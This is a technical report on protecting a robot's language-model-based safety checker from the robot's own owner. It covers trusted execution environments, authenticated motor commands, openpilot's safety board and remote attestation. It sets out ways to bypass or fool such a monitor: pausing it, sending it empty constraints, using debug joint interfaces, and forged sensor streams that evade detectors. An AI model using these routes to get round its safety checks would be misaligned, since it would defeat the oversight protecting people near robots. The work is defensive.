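A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor, the software that divides the real hardware among virtual machines, can normally read all their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor blocks access to the memory or encrypts it so that the hypervisor can't read it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this on servers, mostly for customers who, as the Georgia Tech page *TEE.fail* puts it, upload data to machines they do not control. Arm introduced its equivalent in its ninth-generation architecture,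 so the Orin, which has eighth-generation cores, lacks it.

A confidential virtual machine appeals to robot makers because it can have many gigabytes of memory and run an ordinary copy of Linux, so the entire checker would fit, including its language model. But the host system still decides when the virtual machine runs, and usually supplies its network, disk and camera images. *Ringmaster* (Habeeb and Chen, 2026) notes that when a protected program relies on an untrusted operating system for scheduling, an attacker can delay the program's memory requests or kill it. An owner with root access to the host could therefore pause the checker for as long as he liked, without reading or changing any of it.

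The GPU is also a problem. TII's *NVIDIA Jetson Orin GPU Passthrough to gpu-vm* describes how to give an Orin's GPU to an ordinary virtual machine, whose memory the host can still read. The virtual machine's requests to reset the GPU, change its clock or control its power still pass through the host. Even if this design had memory protection, the host's owner could presumably slow the GPU down.

### A separate safety processor

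A safety processor is a small computer with its own memory, program storage and clock. The main computer sends it plans over a cable. An owner with root access on the main computer can't access the safety processor's memory unless the maker has left an update or debug command open on that cable. The owner can still send false maps or malformed messages, so a damaging bug is most likely to be in the code that reads incoming messages. The safety processor also needs its own secure boot, or the owner can replace its program.

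*A Trusted Safety Verifier for Process Controller Code* (McLaughlin, Zonouz and colleagues, 2014) is an early example of this approach. The researchers wanted to protect programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery. The Stuxnet malware had uploaded malicious code to such controllers to damage centrifuges. The researchers placed a Raspberry Pi on the line between the control network and the controller, where it examined every new program before the controller received it.

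Like RoboGuard, their verifier uses rules in linear temporal logic. For a traffic light, `G(!(green_1 & green_2))` means two crossing roads never have a green light at the same time. The verifier translates the controller's program into a simpler language with no hidden side effects. It groups all inputs that lead to the same result, because trying every value of a single 32-bit input would mean over four billion cases. It uses these groups to build a graph of what the program can do over successive cycles, then searches the graph for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it blocks the program and gives the operator an example of the failure.

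For the traffic light, building a graph 10 steps deep took about a minute on the Raspberry Pi, and 14 steps took 17 minutes, compared with under 10 seconds and 2 minutes on a desktop computer. The rule search added at most another 90 seconds on the Pi. McLaughlin and colleagues report an average total of less than three minutes at a depth of 10. That is acceptable for a factory program that rarely changes, but too slow for a robot that makes a new plan every second. However, a robot's plan is much easier to check because it is a fixed list of actions rather than a program with inputs and loops.

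The verifier accepts new rules only from an operator who is physically present with a special device. Its designers say it is not secure against a privileged insider on the plant floor, and they suggest a physical switch to bypass it in an emergency. A robot's owner always has an insider's physical access, so he could use such a switch to bypass the checker.

| | TrustZone | Confidential virtual machine | Separate safety processor |
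|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A region that Linux cannot reach | A large area that the host cannot read | Its own |
| Processor time | Shares cores with Linux, which normally decides when to call | The host decides | Its own processor |
| Devices | Those the maker assigns to the secure world | Mostly supplied by the host | Those the maker wires to it |
| Owner with root access to the main computer | Can skip the call or send false data | Can pause or delete the checker, or send false data | Can send false data or stop sending plans |
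| Owner with a probe | Can try to read memory traffic, which may be unencrypted | Can try to read encrypted memory traffic | Can try the cable, the debug port or the chip itself |
| Room for a large language model | Unlikely | Yes | No |

### Why the language model does not fit

Suppose RoboGuard's rule-writing stage uses a local language model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each. The weights take up

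8,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 4,000,000,000 bytes,

or about 4 GB, and the model needs more memory while it works. Secure memory is a part of the robot's main memory that the boot software sets aside and Linux can't use. The amount depends on how the maker configures the board, so an assessor should ask for it. Secure operating systems on Arm boards often get only tens of megabytes. With 64 MB, the weights would be about 60 times too large. A maker could reserve far more, but on a Jetson module with 8 GB in total, the model would take over half the memory that the planner and cameras also need.

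It would be slow to keep the weights in ordinary memory and copy them into the secure world piece by piece, checking the hash of each piece. A language model uses all its weights for every token, or fragment of a word, that it writes. If the processor can hash 2 GB per second, checking 4 GB of weights adds two seconds per token, or five minutes for a set of constraints 150 tokens long.

The model also needs the GPU. Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 32 trillion operations to process a 2,000-token description of the rules and the room. That would take 160 seconds on a processor that sustains 200 billion operations per second, and about three seconds on a GPU that sustains 10 trillion.

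Giving the GPU to the secure world creates a new security hole. TrustZone grants memory access to whole devices, so a GPU task from Linux would have the same access as one from the checker. To address this, Wang, Wang and Zhang built AvaGPU on a Jetson AGX Orin. It checks the GPU's memory transfers and accepts tasks from Linux only if they have a valid signature. Mainstream GPUs offer no public way to interrupt a running task, so AvaGPU adds pause points to each task's code and kills tasks that hold up the secure ones.

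AvaGPU slowed programs by 15.87% on average, which a robot maker could probably tolerate. But its design depends on knowing the longest time each safety task can take. A language model takes longer the more text it writes, so the maker would have to cap the output length and decide what the robot does when the model reaches the cap.

### Splitting the checker in two

RoboGuard suggests a less demanding arrangement, because only its rule-writing stage needs a language model. That stage can run on the GPU under Linux. The second stage, which tests a plan against the finished constraints, is small enough for TrustZone or a safety processor.

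For example, `G(!goto(region_1))` becomes an automaton with two states, "no violation so far" and "violated". With 20 such constraints and 50 possible actions, the monitor needs 20 × 2 × 50 = 2,000 table entries, or about 2 KB at one byte each. Checking a plan with 30 actions takes 600 table lookups. The monitor should run the 20 automata side by side, because merging them could produce a single automaton with 2²⁰ (about a million) states. RoboGuard's search for an alternative plan can also stay in Linux, as long as the monitor tests whatever plan the search returns.

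Earlier work has put small monitors inside TrustZone. *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (2019) presents Contego-TEE, a framework that protects motors and similar devices from forged commands. Entering the secure world takes time, so *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (2023) checks only some commands, using a game-theory model to guide the choice. If the invented robot sent each of its 29 joints a command 100 times a second, checking them all separately would require 2,900 switches a second. Checking one plan a second would avoid most of those switches but leave the individual joint commands unchecked.

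With this split, the owner can still corrupt the part in Linux. If the monitor accepts any constraints it receives, an owner with root access can send it an empty list, and the monitor will approve every plan even though it is working as designed.

The maker can limit the damage with a fixed core of constraints, K, that only a signed update can change. The outside stage supplies further constraints, C, and the monitor approves a plan *w* only if

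*w* satisfies K and *w* satisfies C.

Adding constraints can never make more plans acceptable, so a corrupted outside stage cannot weaken K. If the owner empties C, the plan still has to satisfy K. He could also send constraints that no plan can meet, but then the robot would refuse every plan.

Deciding what to put in K is difficult. A limit on speed or force is the same in every room, but "do not enter region 12" makes sense only while someone vulnerable is there, and the monitor gets that information from the outside stage. The fixed core can therefore stop the robot from swinging its arm at full speed, but probably not from carrying bleach to a child.

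| What the owner corrupts | What the monitor still blocks | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The language model or its constraints | Plans that break the fixed core | Plans that are dangerous only in this particular scene |
| The map | Plans that break core rules that do not depend on the map | Plans that endanger people missing from the map |
| The program that turns region names into coordinates | Plans with forbidden names in them | A plan for region 3 that actually sends the robot to region 12 |

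The maker can recover some of the lost protection by having the monitor write simple constraints itself. Ordinary code, without a language model, could add a rule against hitting each person on the map. An owner would then have to falsify the map as well as the constraints. The monitor could also approve coordinates instead of names, to close the gap in the table's last row.

Alternatively, the language model could run on the maker's server, which would sign the constraints together with a hash of the map and a fresh random number. An owner with root access to the robot could not forge the signed constraints. However, the constraints would still depend on whatever map the robot sent, and the robot would need a network connection whenever the scene changed. If the owner kept the robot offline, it would either refuse most jobs or fall back on the fixed core.

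### Making sure the checker gets to run

The basic TrustZone design does not guarantee any processor time to a program in the secure world. Habeeb and Chen had difficulty finding real products that use a TEE to make sure a program runs on time. In the deployed machines they know of, TEEs seem mostly to handle secure boot and cryptography, where a delay is only an inconvenience.

Engineers describe a repeating task by the longest time it takes, C, and the interval at which it has to run, T. If C is 2 milliseconds and T is 100 milliseconds, the monitor uses at most 2% of one core. The secure world can reserve this time only if it has its own timer to interrupt Linux. Even if it reserves 3 milliseconds, an owner can make that too short by halving the processor's speed, which raises C to 4 milliseconds.

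RT-TEE, a research system from 2022, defends against this attack. It needs hardware that can control all access to devices, a secure timer, and a clock that Linux cannot change. A top-level scheduler in the secure world divides processor time between the two worlds, while Linux keeps its complicated scheduler for its own programs. RT-TEE also checks requests to devices and limits how long an ordinary program can occupy one.

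In *Demo*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested RT-TEE on a simulated drone that replayed recorded flight data. The attacker controlled the ordinary operating system and halved the processor's frequency. With standard OP-TEE, the drone strayed more than 3 metres from its course and would have hit machinery. RT-TEE blocked the frequency change while critical tasks were running, and the drone stayed close to its course. This is one attack in a simulator, but it shows that an intact program in a TEE can still fail dangerously because it runs too slowly.

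Later projects have made the idea more practical. A talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, *Keeping safety-critical programs alive when Linux isn’t able to*, describes a real-time scheduler inside OP-TEE, which Jetsons already use. AvaGPU extends the guarantee to GPU tasks. Habeeb and Chen's Ringmaster lets a secure program use Linux's files and network through shared queues, without waiting for a reply. If Linux stops responding, the secure program continues with a few devices of its own. On a drone with a Raspberry Pi 4, Ringmaster reduced throughput by 0–3% compared with ordinary programs.

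Habeeb and Chen's definition of timeliness suits a plan monitor. A secure program must send a valid message within a time T, and it needs at most half of T to check a message from Linux and send it on. If a valid message arrives from Linux in the first half of T, the program sends it on. Otherwise, it sends a safe replacement. With T set to one second, the invented robot's monitor would send "stop and hold position" if no valid plan arrived within half a second.

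Guaranteeing processor time to the secure world can disrupt the software outside it. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (2026) deals with secure code that runs for so long without interruption that the ordinary real-time system loses track of time. The invented robot avoids the worst version of this because it keeps its balance on a separate computer. A cheaper robot that balances and checks plans on the same chip might stumble if its safety checker runs too long without interruption.

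A simpler option is to make the motors move only with a recent approval from the monitor. An owner who keeps the monitor from running then gets a useless robot that stands still. The monitor still has to run often enough for normal work, and the robot needs a safe way to stop. Li, Wang and Zhang, in *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, criticise the common practice of crashing a program on detecting an attack, because a machine in motion may need that program. For instance, a humanoid that cuts power to its legs while carrying a pan of hot oil could hurt somebody who had nothing to do with the tampering.

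### Probes on the memory bus

These research systems defend against an attacker who controls the software, but not against one who opens the case. Habeeb and Chen assume that the attacker has no physical access to the chip and can't intercept signals on the memory or device wires. Wang, Wang and Zhang also exclude physical attacks. A determined robot owner could violate both papers' assumptions.

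In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on server TEEs. The attacks read or interfere with the traffic between a processor and its memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on machines with DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail, published a month later, works on the newer DDR5. TEE.fail takes about three minutes, and the attacker must also control the operating system kernel. That requirement gives cloud customers some protection, but a robot owner with root access may already meet it.

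The equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Earlier research had put the price of such a set-up at around $170,000. The researchers, who are from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology according to SecurityWeek, extracted cryptographic keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including, in some cases, the secret attestation keys of fully updated machines. With such keys, an attacker can also defeat Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs and run AI workloads that appear to have TEE protection but have none.

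According to SC Media, the attack exploits Intel and AMD's use of deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them, and use the pattern to work out a key. Neither company plans a fix, and both regard such physical attacks as outside what their products are meant to resist. That position is defensible for a locked data centre, but it means a robot maker can't cite these products as protection against the owner.

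The results apply only partly to robots. Server memory sits in slots, which makes it easy to insert a device between the memory and the board. Jetson modules have their memory soldered on, so the same equipment won't fit and the work takes more skill. But TrustZone controls access inside the chip and does not by itself encrypt the data that leaves it. If a robot's chip stores secure memory unencrypted, someone who taps the wires can read it directly, without the analysis that TEE.fail required. The maker should be able to say whether the chip encrypts that memory and can detect changes to it.

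Reading a robot's memory is not enough to remove a plan checker, because the checker's rules need not be secret. But if the monitor signs its approvals with a key in main memory, an owner who reads that key can sign his own approvals and send them to the motors. As with the attestation key, giving each robot its own signing key limits the damage to one machine.

A small monitor is easier than a large one to protect against attacks on the external memory wires. Its 2 KB table, code and keys could fit in memory inside the processor or microcontroller, so they would never cross those wires. The owner would then have to attack the chip itself, for example with fault injection. A 4 GB language model can't get the same protection, because no robot chip has that much internal memory.

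## Making the motors and sensors depend on the checker

Even a checker that nobody can alter is useless if the motors also accept commands from other senders. On the invented robot, every motor command must pass through the checker. To ensure this, the maker has to find every path to a motor, including the ones it built for its own technicians.

### Every path to a motor

The intended path runs from the planner through the checker to the balance computer, then over the joint bus to the 29 motor controllers. An owner who wants to avoid the checker could use any of these paths:

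| Path around the checker | Why it exists | How the maker could close it |
|---|---|---|
| A new program on the balance computer | Updates and repairs | Secure boot on that computer too, and a rule that it acts only on approved plans |
| A laptop on the joint bus | The wires have to run through the whole body | Motor controllers that reject commands without proof of origin |
| Service ports | Calibrating joints and updating their firmware | Signed tools only, with very low force while a tool is connected |
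| Remote control | Moving the robot by hand and stopping it in an emergency | Send everything except the stop command through a monitor |
| Official programming interface | Customers who write their own software | Leave it out, or send its commands through the same monitor |

Remote control needs different rules from the planner because a person with a joystick sends speeds and directions, not a plan that a plan checker can examine.

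The G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, is built much like the invented robot. According to a guide from Weston Robot, one computer drives the motors and is closed to users, and a second, a Jetson Orin NX, runs the customer's programs. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) also describes the robot's outside connections, which include a phone app, Bluetooth and a cloud service. Closing the motor computer to users looks like a good start for a plan checker, but Unitree also provides an official way to command the joints.

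### Robots sold with direct joint control

Unitree tells developers how to control the speed, position and torque of the G1 robot's joints. They first switch the robot to a debug mode, which makes the built-in motion control exit completely, according to Unitree's *High-level motion service interface*. Unitree also supplies an example program that sends joint commands 500 times a second. If a plan checker ran on this robot, the owner could use these instructions to bypass it.

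Third-party software already uses this interface. Hugging Face's *Unitree G1* explains how to run the robot with LeRobot, an open-source robotics library. A student project described in Carnegie Mellon University's *System Interface* controls a 29-joint G1 with both walking and joint commands.

The wiki page *unitree g1* warns that the robot may accept joint commands while its built-in controller is still running, and try to carry out both sets of commands at once. It suggests a gate that lets only one kind of command through. A plan checker also needs a gate like this, somewhere the owner can't reprogram it.

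Makers of legged robots commonly let developers control the joints directly. Rainbow Robotics' *Level 0 Developer Guide* offers control of position, torque and gain for each joint, and recommends it to people who write their own walking software. Dobot's *Low-Level API Documentation* includes motor commands for a four-legged robot, and MagicLab's *Low-Level Motion Control Service* lets developers set how often the robot sends them. By contrast, Lenovo's *Low-Level Motion Service Interfaces* lists functions for reading joint data and clearing errors, but none for moving a joint.

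Boston Dynamics gives customers restricted control over the joints of its four-legged robot Spot. Its *Joint Control API (Beta)* requires a special licence. Every command must include an end time, so that the robot doesn't keep executing an old one, and the robot cuts requested positions and torques down to its own limits. These precautions help against programming mistakes but do little against a licensed customer who wants the robot to do something harmful within those limits.

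Researchers buy robots partly for control of the joints, so a maker who adds a plan checker must either lose those customers or sell them a separate developer model.

### Authenticated motor commands

To stop a laptop on the joint bus from moving the robot, the motor controllers need a way to tell genuine commands from forged ones. Unitree's documentation for the G1 lists a checksum at the end of the joint command message, but no tag that depends on a secret key. A checksum can reveal accidental errors, such as a bit changed by electrical noise, but not forgery, because anyone who writes a message can also compute its checksum.

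A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. Suppose the trusted sender and the controller of joint 7 share a key k₇. For each command *c*, the sender adds 1 to a counter *n* and computes

t = MAC(k₇, n, c).

The checker sends the counter *n*, the command *c* and the tag *t*. The controller recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key k₇, and moves the motor only if the two tags match and *n* is higher than in the last command it accepted. An owner without k₇ can't produce a valid tag. If he records a genuine command and replays it later, the tag is still correct, but the controller rejects the command because its counter is too low.

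A restart could reset the counter and make old recordings usable again. To prevent this, the controller can send a fresh random number at each start, which both sides can combine with k₇ to make a new session key. Recordings from earlier sessions will then have the wrong tags.

The tags take up space on the bus. *SoK* mentions a research humanoid whose balance loop runs 1,000 times a second. At that rate, 16-byte tags for 29 joints add

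29 × 1,000 × 16 × 8 = 3,712,000 bits per second,

or about 3.7 Mbit/s. Shortening the tags to 4 bytes reduces this to about 0.9 Mbit/s. The sender could also put all 29 commands for one cycle under a single 16-byte tag, which adds only 0.13 Mbit/s.

Whether that is a lot depends on the speed of the bus. Classic CAN, the traditional network inside cars, carries at most 1 Mbit/s. Its successor, CAN FD, often carries data at about 5 Mbit/s, and EtherCAT, a factory network, runs at 100 Mbit/s.

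| Tags | Added data | Share of classic CAN | Share of CAN FD | Share of EtherCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bytes for each command | 3.71 Mbit/s | 371% | 74% | 3.7% |
| 4 bytes for each command | 0.93 Mbit/s | 93% | 19% | 0.9% |
| 16 bytes for each cycle | 0.13 Mbit/s | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |

The commands also take up bandwidth, as do the counters, addresses and error checks in every message. On either kind of CAN, the maker would probably have to spread 29 joints over several buses even without tags. On EtherCAT, full-length tags use almost none of the available bandwidth.

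Short tags are easier to guess than long ones, but guessing them still takes too long to be useful. A 4-byte tag has about 4.3 billion possible values. An owner who tried 1,000 a second would need about 25 days on average, and 50 at most, to find the right tag for one command, and that command would move one joint for a thousandth of a second.

A single tag for each cycle requires every controller to receive all 29 commands before it can check its own, and all the controllers need the same key. An owner who extracts that key from one joint can then command the whole body, whereas with separate keys he could command only that joint. The G1's existing message would suit a single tag because it has slots for 35 motors and 16 reserved bytes, though Unitree may need those bytes for something else.

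*SoK* describes an experiment in which delays of a few microseconds made the research humanoid's balance loop miss its deadlines, and the robot fell. A maker who adds tags should therefore test them on a walking robot with the processor under heavy load.

A replacement motor controller arrives without the robot's key, so someone has to pair the two. If a repair shop can load any key into any controller, the owner can load his own key into all 29 and drive them from a laptop. The controller should therefore accept a key only from a sender that presents a certificate signed by the maker, and should not run its motor until it has a key. If all the joints share one key, the sender must also check that the new part is genuine, because a fake controller would receive the key for the whole robot. This exchange can happen inside the robot, so repairs don't have to depend on the maker's servers, but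 the maker then decides who can produce spare parts.

All of this fails if the owner can replace the motor controllers' firmware. According to *SoK*, humanoids mostly use unsigned firmware. The owner of such a robot could install a version that ignores the tags, and if the same file works on every unit, other owners could reuse it. Each motor controller therefore needs its own secure boot and a closed debug port. The owner could still wire a generic controller to each motor, but that would mean opening and recalibrating 29 joints.

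### From an approved plan to joint commands

A valid tag shows which device sent a command, but not whether the command belongs to an approved plan. The joint commands don't exist until the balance computer calculates them, so either that computer or a device after it has to compute the tags.

Suppose the checker approves "hand over the cup", and the movement takes four seconds. The balance computer turns it into 4 × 1,000 × 29 = 116,000 joint commands. In the format that Boston Dynamics uses, a command gives a desired position *q*\*, speed *v*\* and torque *τ*\*, and two gains that set how strongly the motor corrects errors. With measured position *q* and speed *v*, the motor's torque is

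τ = k₁(q\* − q) + k₂(v\* − v) + τ\*.

None of these numbers shows whether there is coffee in the cup or a child in front of the robot. A program that tests plans against rules such as "do not enter region 12" cannot apply those rules to the numbers. An owner who controls the balance computer could therefore get the checker to approve handing over a cup and then send the commands for a punch.

Feng and colleagues point out that guardrails for text do not check whether an action is within the limits of the robot's body and surroundings, and that a harmless-sounding instruction can lead to a dangerous movement. They recommend checking both what a plan means and whether it is physically feasible, and adding safeguards that can block commands while the robot moves. A maker has roughly three ways to do this.

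The monitor could approve movement half a second at a time. The balance computer would send it the planned positions of the robot's 29 joints for the next half-second, sampled every 20 milliseconds, which comes to 25 × 29 = 725 numbers. From these and the robot's dimensions, the monitor can calculate where the hands will be and how close they will come to anyone on the map. If it approved the plan, it would sign it with an expiry time, and a trusted program in front of the motors would block commands that strayed too far from the plan.

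This suits arms better than legs. *SoK* gives 1 to 10 milliseconds as the usual time limit for this kind of control, so a humanoid that trips can't wait half a second for permission to take a step. The maker could allow the legs much wider deviations, but then the monitor might not stop a kick.

A simpler, low-level monitor examines every joint command without knowing the plan, and blocks those that exceed limits on speed, torque or position. The program can be small and fast, but it applies the same limits whether the robot's hand holds a cup or a knife. Fixed hardware limits on force and speed are a separate safeguard that works whatever software the robot runs.

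The maker could also accept that the checker judges only plans, not the movements the balance computer produces from them. The balance computer would run only signed firmware and act only on plans that carry the checker's tag, and the maker would trust it to translate them faithfully. This is probably the most realistic choice for a first product, since it needs no new method for judging movements. The safety claim would then depend on the balance computer as much as on the checker, so an assessor would have to examine both.

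### A safety microcontroller that owners can change

openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai, shows how a low-level monitor works in practice. It steers the car and controls its speed while the driver stays alert. The main program, which includes a neural network, runs on a device in the car. Its commands reach the car's network through the panda, a board with its own microcontroller. According to *Welcome to panda*, the board's program includes safety rules written for each type of vehicle.

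*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post on comma.ai's blog, explains that the panda uses a variable called `controls_allowed` to let control messages pass when the driver turns on cruise control and to block them again when the driver cancels it or touches the brake. The panda also limits steering commands so that the driver has time to react. According to comma.ai's documentation page *Safety*, maximum steering under this limit takes 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre sideways.

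None of these limits depends on the neural network, so comma.ai tells owners they may change the models, the controls and even the sensors, as long as they don't change the panda's code or the driver monitoring. A robot maker could likewise put a fixed core of constraints on a small processor and leave everything else open to change.

A humanoid is harder to protect in this way. The blog post notes that doing nothing is always a safe option in a system like openpilot, because the driver can take over. Nobody can take over for a humanoid halfway down a staircase with a heavy box. The panda also enforces only part of comma.ai's safety model. The program that checks whether the driver is paying attention runs on the main device and relies on a camera.

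Because openpilot is open source, an owner can also modify the panda's safety code. comma.ai's rules forbid modified copies from disabling or weakening the driver monitoring or the checks for excessive steering and acceleration. A copy with altered safety code can't use the openpilot trademark, and it must pass all the safety tests, including new tests for whatever its author changed. If a copy breaks the rules, comma.ai bans its developer and users from its servers.

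This policy relies on owners wanting the name, the servers or the safety itself, and an owner who wants none of them can ignore it. Most drivers have a strong reason to keep the panda's limits because they are in the car. A robot's owner may be in another room when the robot hurts somebody, so a robot maker can't count on the same self-interest.

### False inputs to an intact checker

A safety limit that depends on a measurement fails if the measurement is false. In a letter that an openpilot user posted on a forum under the title *Sent C&D on MIT Licensed Code*, comma.ai's lawyers accuse him of "spoofing" his car's speed to manipulate the steering. Cars can allow much stronger steering at parking speed than on a motorway, so a steering computer that receives a false low speed may permit movements at high speed that its limits should prevent, even though nobody has changed its program. The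 letter gives only comma.ai's side, and the user objects that the company is claiming trademark infringement over open-source code.

A plan checker has the same weakness, because it judges plans against a map built from sensor data. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on ROS 2, a widely used software framework in which a robot's programs exchange messages. ROS 2's security extension encrypts and authenticates messages only after a program hands them over for sending. The attack changes messages just before that point, so the extension authenticates false data as genuine.

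Researchers tested the attack on a Franka robot arm that was supposed to pick up an object and put it elsewhere. The attacker steered the real arm while a simulated copy carried out the correct task. The attack replaced the real arm's joint readings with readings from the simulation, so the operator's screen showed the arm working normally. The attack succeeded in all 200 trials, 100 with the security extension and 100 without it.

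Raw simulation data would have been fairly easy to spot, because a real arm trembles slightly even when it stands still. Shen and colleagues therefore added realistic vibration, drift and friction to the simulated movement and calculated the position, speed and torque from it, so that all three agreed. They then ran the attack 100 times against each of four detectors:

| What the detector examines | Raw simulation data undetected | Full attack undetected |
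|---|---|---|
| Whether values stay within normal ranges | 97% | 98% |
| Whether speed matches the change in position | 11% | 100% |
| Whether the joints tremble together like a real arm | 5% | 95% |
| Whether readings change over time like a real arm's | 13% | 87% |

Three of the detectors caught most of the crude forgeries, so such checks stop people who make little effort. But an owner with plenty of time could make a better forgery, or download one. The camera results are weaker because Shen and colleagues forged only images of the finished task, and consider it impractical to forge matching live video from several cameras.

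Their attacker has less access than a robot's owner and a different target. The attack starts when the victim installs a malicious software package. The attacker has no administrator rights or physical access, and wants to deceive someone else who relies on the robot's reports. A robot's owner, with full physical access, wants to feed false data to a checker inside his own machine. He doesn't need the flaw in ROS 2, because he can unplug a camera and connect something else in its place.

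Shen and colleagues propose that a trusted chip at the sensor should sign each reading together with a counter, so that software handling the reading later can't forge or replay it. The invented robot's motor controllers could tag their joint readings with the keys they already have, which would roughly double the tag traffic on the bus. A camera sending 30 colour images a second at 640 × 480 pixels produces about 28 MB of data a second. At a hashing speed of 2 GB per second, checking that data takes under 2% of one processor core.

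Signed readings would stop an owner from replacing the camera or editing its images on the way to the checker, but he could still hold a photograph of an empty room in front of the lens, and the camera would sign the resulting image. Comparing several sensors makes this harder, because a flat photograph doesn't match the distances that a laser scanner measures. But laser scanners can be fooled too. *SoK* cites an experiment in which attackers removed about 90% of a target obstacle from a scanner's data, with a success rate of 92.7%. It also describes exhaustive checks of sensor data as impractical because there is so much of it.

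Feeding false data to the sensors makes the robot less useful to its owner if the planner uses the same cameras as the checker. In the Franka experiment, the program that planned the arm's movements also received the false data, so the attacker had to steer the real arm by hand. If the cameras show an empty room, the robot can't find the person its owner wants it to approach. To keep the robot useful, the owner has to remove only selected things from the checker's view, steer the robot himself or give the planner a separate camera. The maker can make this harder by having both programs use the same signed images, and by limiting the robot to slow movements when sensor readings conflict or a camera is missing.

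## Proving to an outsider that the checker is running

Signed software, an isolated checker and authenticated motor commands are all inside the robot, where an outsider can't see whether they still work. Suppose a contractor brings one of the invented robots to a warehouse. Before letting it in, the warehouse operator wants to know whether the maker's plan checker is still running. The operator can't rely much on the contractor's word, because he may have removed the checker himself. Remote attestation gives the operator a report signed by the robot's hardware.

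### Attester, verifier and relying party

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, divides the work among three main roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier judges that evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. In the warehouse example, the robot is the attester, a server run by the maker or an independent laboratory is the verifier, and the warehouse operator is the relying party.

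The maker must give the verifier a list of reference values (the correct hashes for each approved software release) and a certificate stating that the robot's attestation key belongs to genuine hardware.

The result can reach the operator by two routes. In the passport model, the robot sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and presents it to the operator on arrival. In the background-check model, the robot gives its evidence to the operator, who forwards it to the verifier. The passport model works even at a site with no network, but the result may be hours old by the time the robot arrives.

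### One exchange with the invented robot

The evidence comes from measured boot, which hashes each program before it runs, records the hash and continues booting whatever the hash is. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) contrasts this with secure boot, which halts the machine when a signature is wrong.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) holds these records. It can be a separate chip or, as on the Jetson Orin, firmware inside a trusted execution environment. According to NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM*, a separate chip comes with an identity certificate, but the device's manufacturer must give each firmware TPM its own certificate in the factory. Developers can also simulate the firmware TPM on a board with no fuses set, according to the forum post *SecEdge SEC-TPM development kits available online now*. This is useful for testing, but an assessor should check that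 no robot ships in this state.

Software cannot write a value of its choice into a TPM register. It can only extend the register with the hash of another file *m*:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(*m*)),

where ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. The final value therefore depends on every file and on their order.

As a toy example, suppose the formula is (7 × R_old + h) mod 100, which keeps the last two digits, and the register starts at 0. If the checker program, the rule file and the model weights have the hashes 42, 17 and 88, the register goes to 42, then 11, then 65. If the owner edits one rule and the rule file's hash becomes 18, the register goes to 42, then 12, then 72. In this toy version, the owner could easily find another file that brings the register back to 65, but a real hash function prevents this.

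A TPM has several registers, so the verifier can tell roughly where a change occurred. NVIDIA's network switches use register 0 for the firmware, 4 for the boot loader and kernel, and 7 for the secure boot keys. *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (2019), which proposed TPMs for robots, lists register 10 for the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a Linux feature that hashes files as the system opens them. Suppose the invented robot follows this scheme and also uses register 9 for the initial file system.

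| What the owner changes | Register that changes |
|---|---|
| UEFI firmware | 0 |
| Linux kernel | 4 |
| The list of keys that UEFI accepts | 7 |
| The start-up script in the initial file system | 9 |
| One rule in the rule file | 10 |
| A motor controller's firmware | None |
| The wiring, by connecting a laptop to the joint bus | None |
| The camera's view, by holding up a photograph | None |

The numbering varies between products, so an assessor needs the maker's own list. IMA measures only the files its policy covers, so the maker has to include the rules and the weights in that policy. Hashing the weights takes about two seconds, as calculated earlier, but the robot only has to do this when it loads them.

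The exchange at the warehouse door then runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends a fresh random number *n* and notes the time.
2. The robot briefly stops measuring new files. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) includes this pause because a file measured at the wrong moment could change the register without appearing in the log, and an honest device would then fail.
3. The TPM signs *n* together with the values of registers 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10, using the robot's attestation key.
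4. The robot sends the signed values, its certificate and the log of files that went into register 10.
5. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and *n*, and rejects a reply that took too long.
6. The verifier compares registers 0, 4, 7 and 9 with the maker's reference values. Linux may open files in a different order at each start, so register 10 has no single correct value. The verifier recalculates it from the log, then looks up each file's hash.
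7. The operator receives the result and decides whether to open the door.

If the contractor has edited the rule file, registers 0 to 9 match, but the log shows an unknown hash for that file. If he also edits the log to show the original hash, 17 in the toy version, the verifier calculates 65 from the log. The check still fails because the TPM has signed 72.

An old release with a known flaw would pass a plain hash comparison, because its files are genuine. *PDRIMA* (2025), a design for measuring software inside Arm TrustZone, avoids this by storing a minimum acceptable version next to each reference hash.

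All of this covers only the main computer. Birkholz and colleagues call a machine like the invented robot a composite device, in which each part has to produce its own evidence and one part collects it. The robot's two computers and 29 motor controllers would produce 31 sets of evidence.

### Changes after the measurement

An attestation report describes a device at the moment of measurement, and Birkholz and colleagues note that the device's state can always change immediately afterwards. IMA hashes a file when the system opens it, so register 10 stays the same if the owner later alters the checker's copy in memory. *Privadome* (2022), a design for delivery drones that attest their start-up and robot software, acknowledges this weakness in its prototype.

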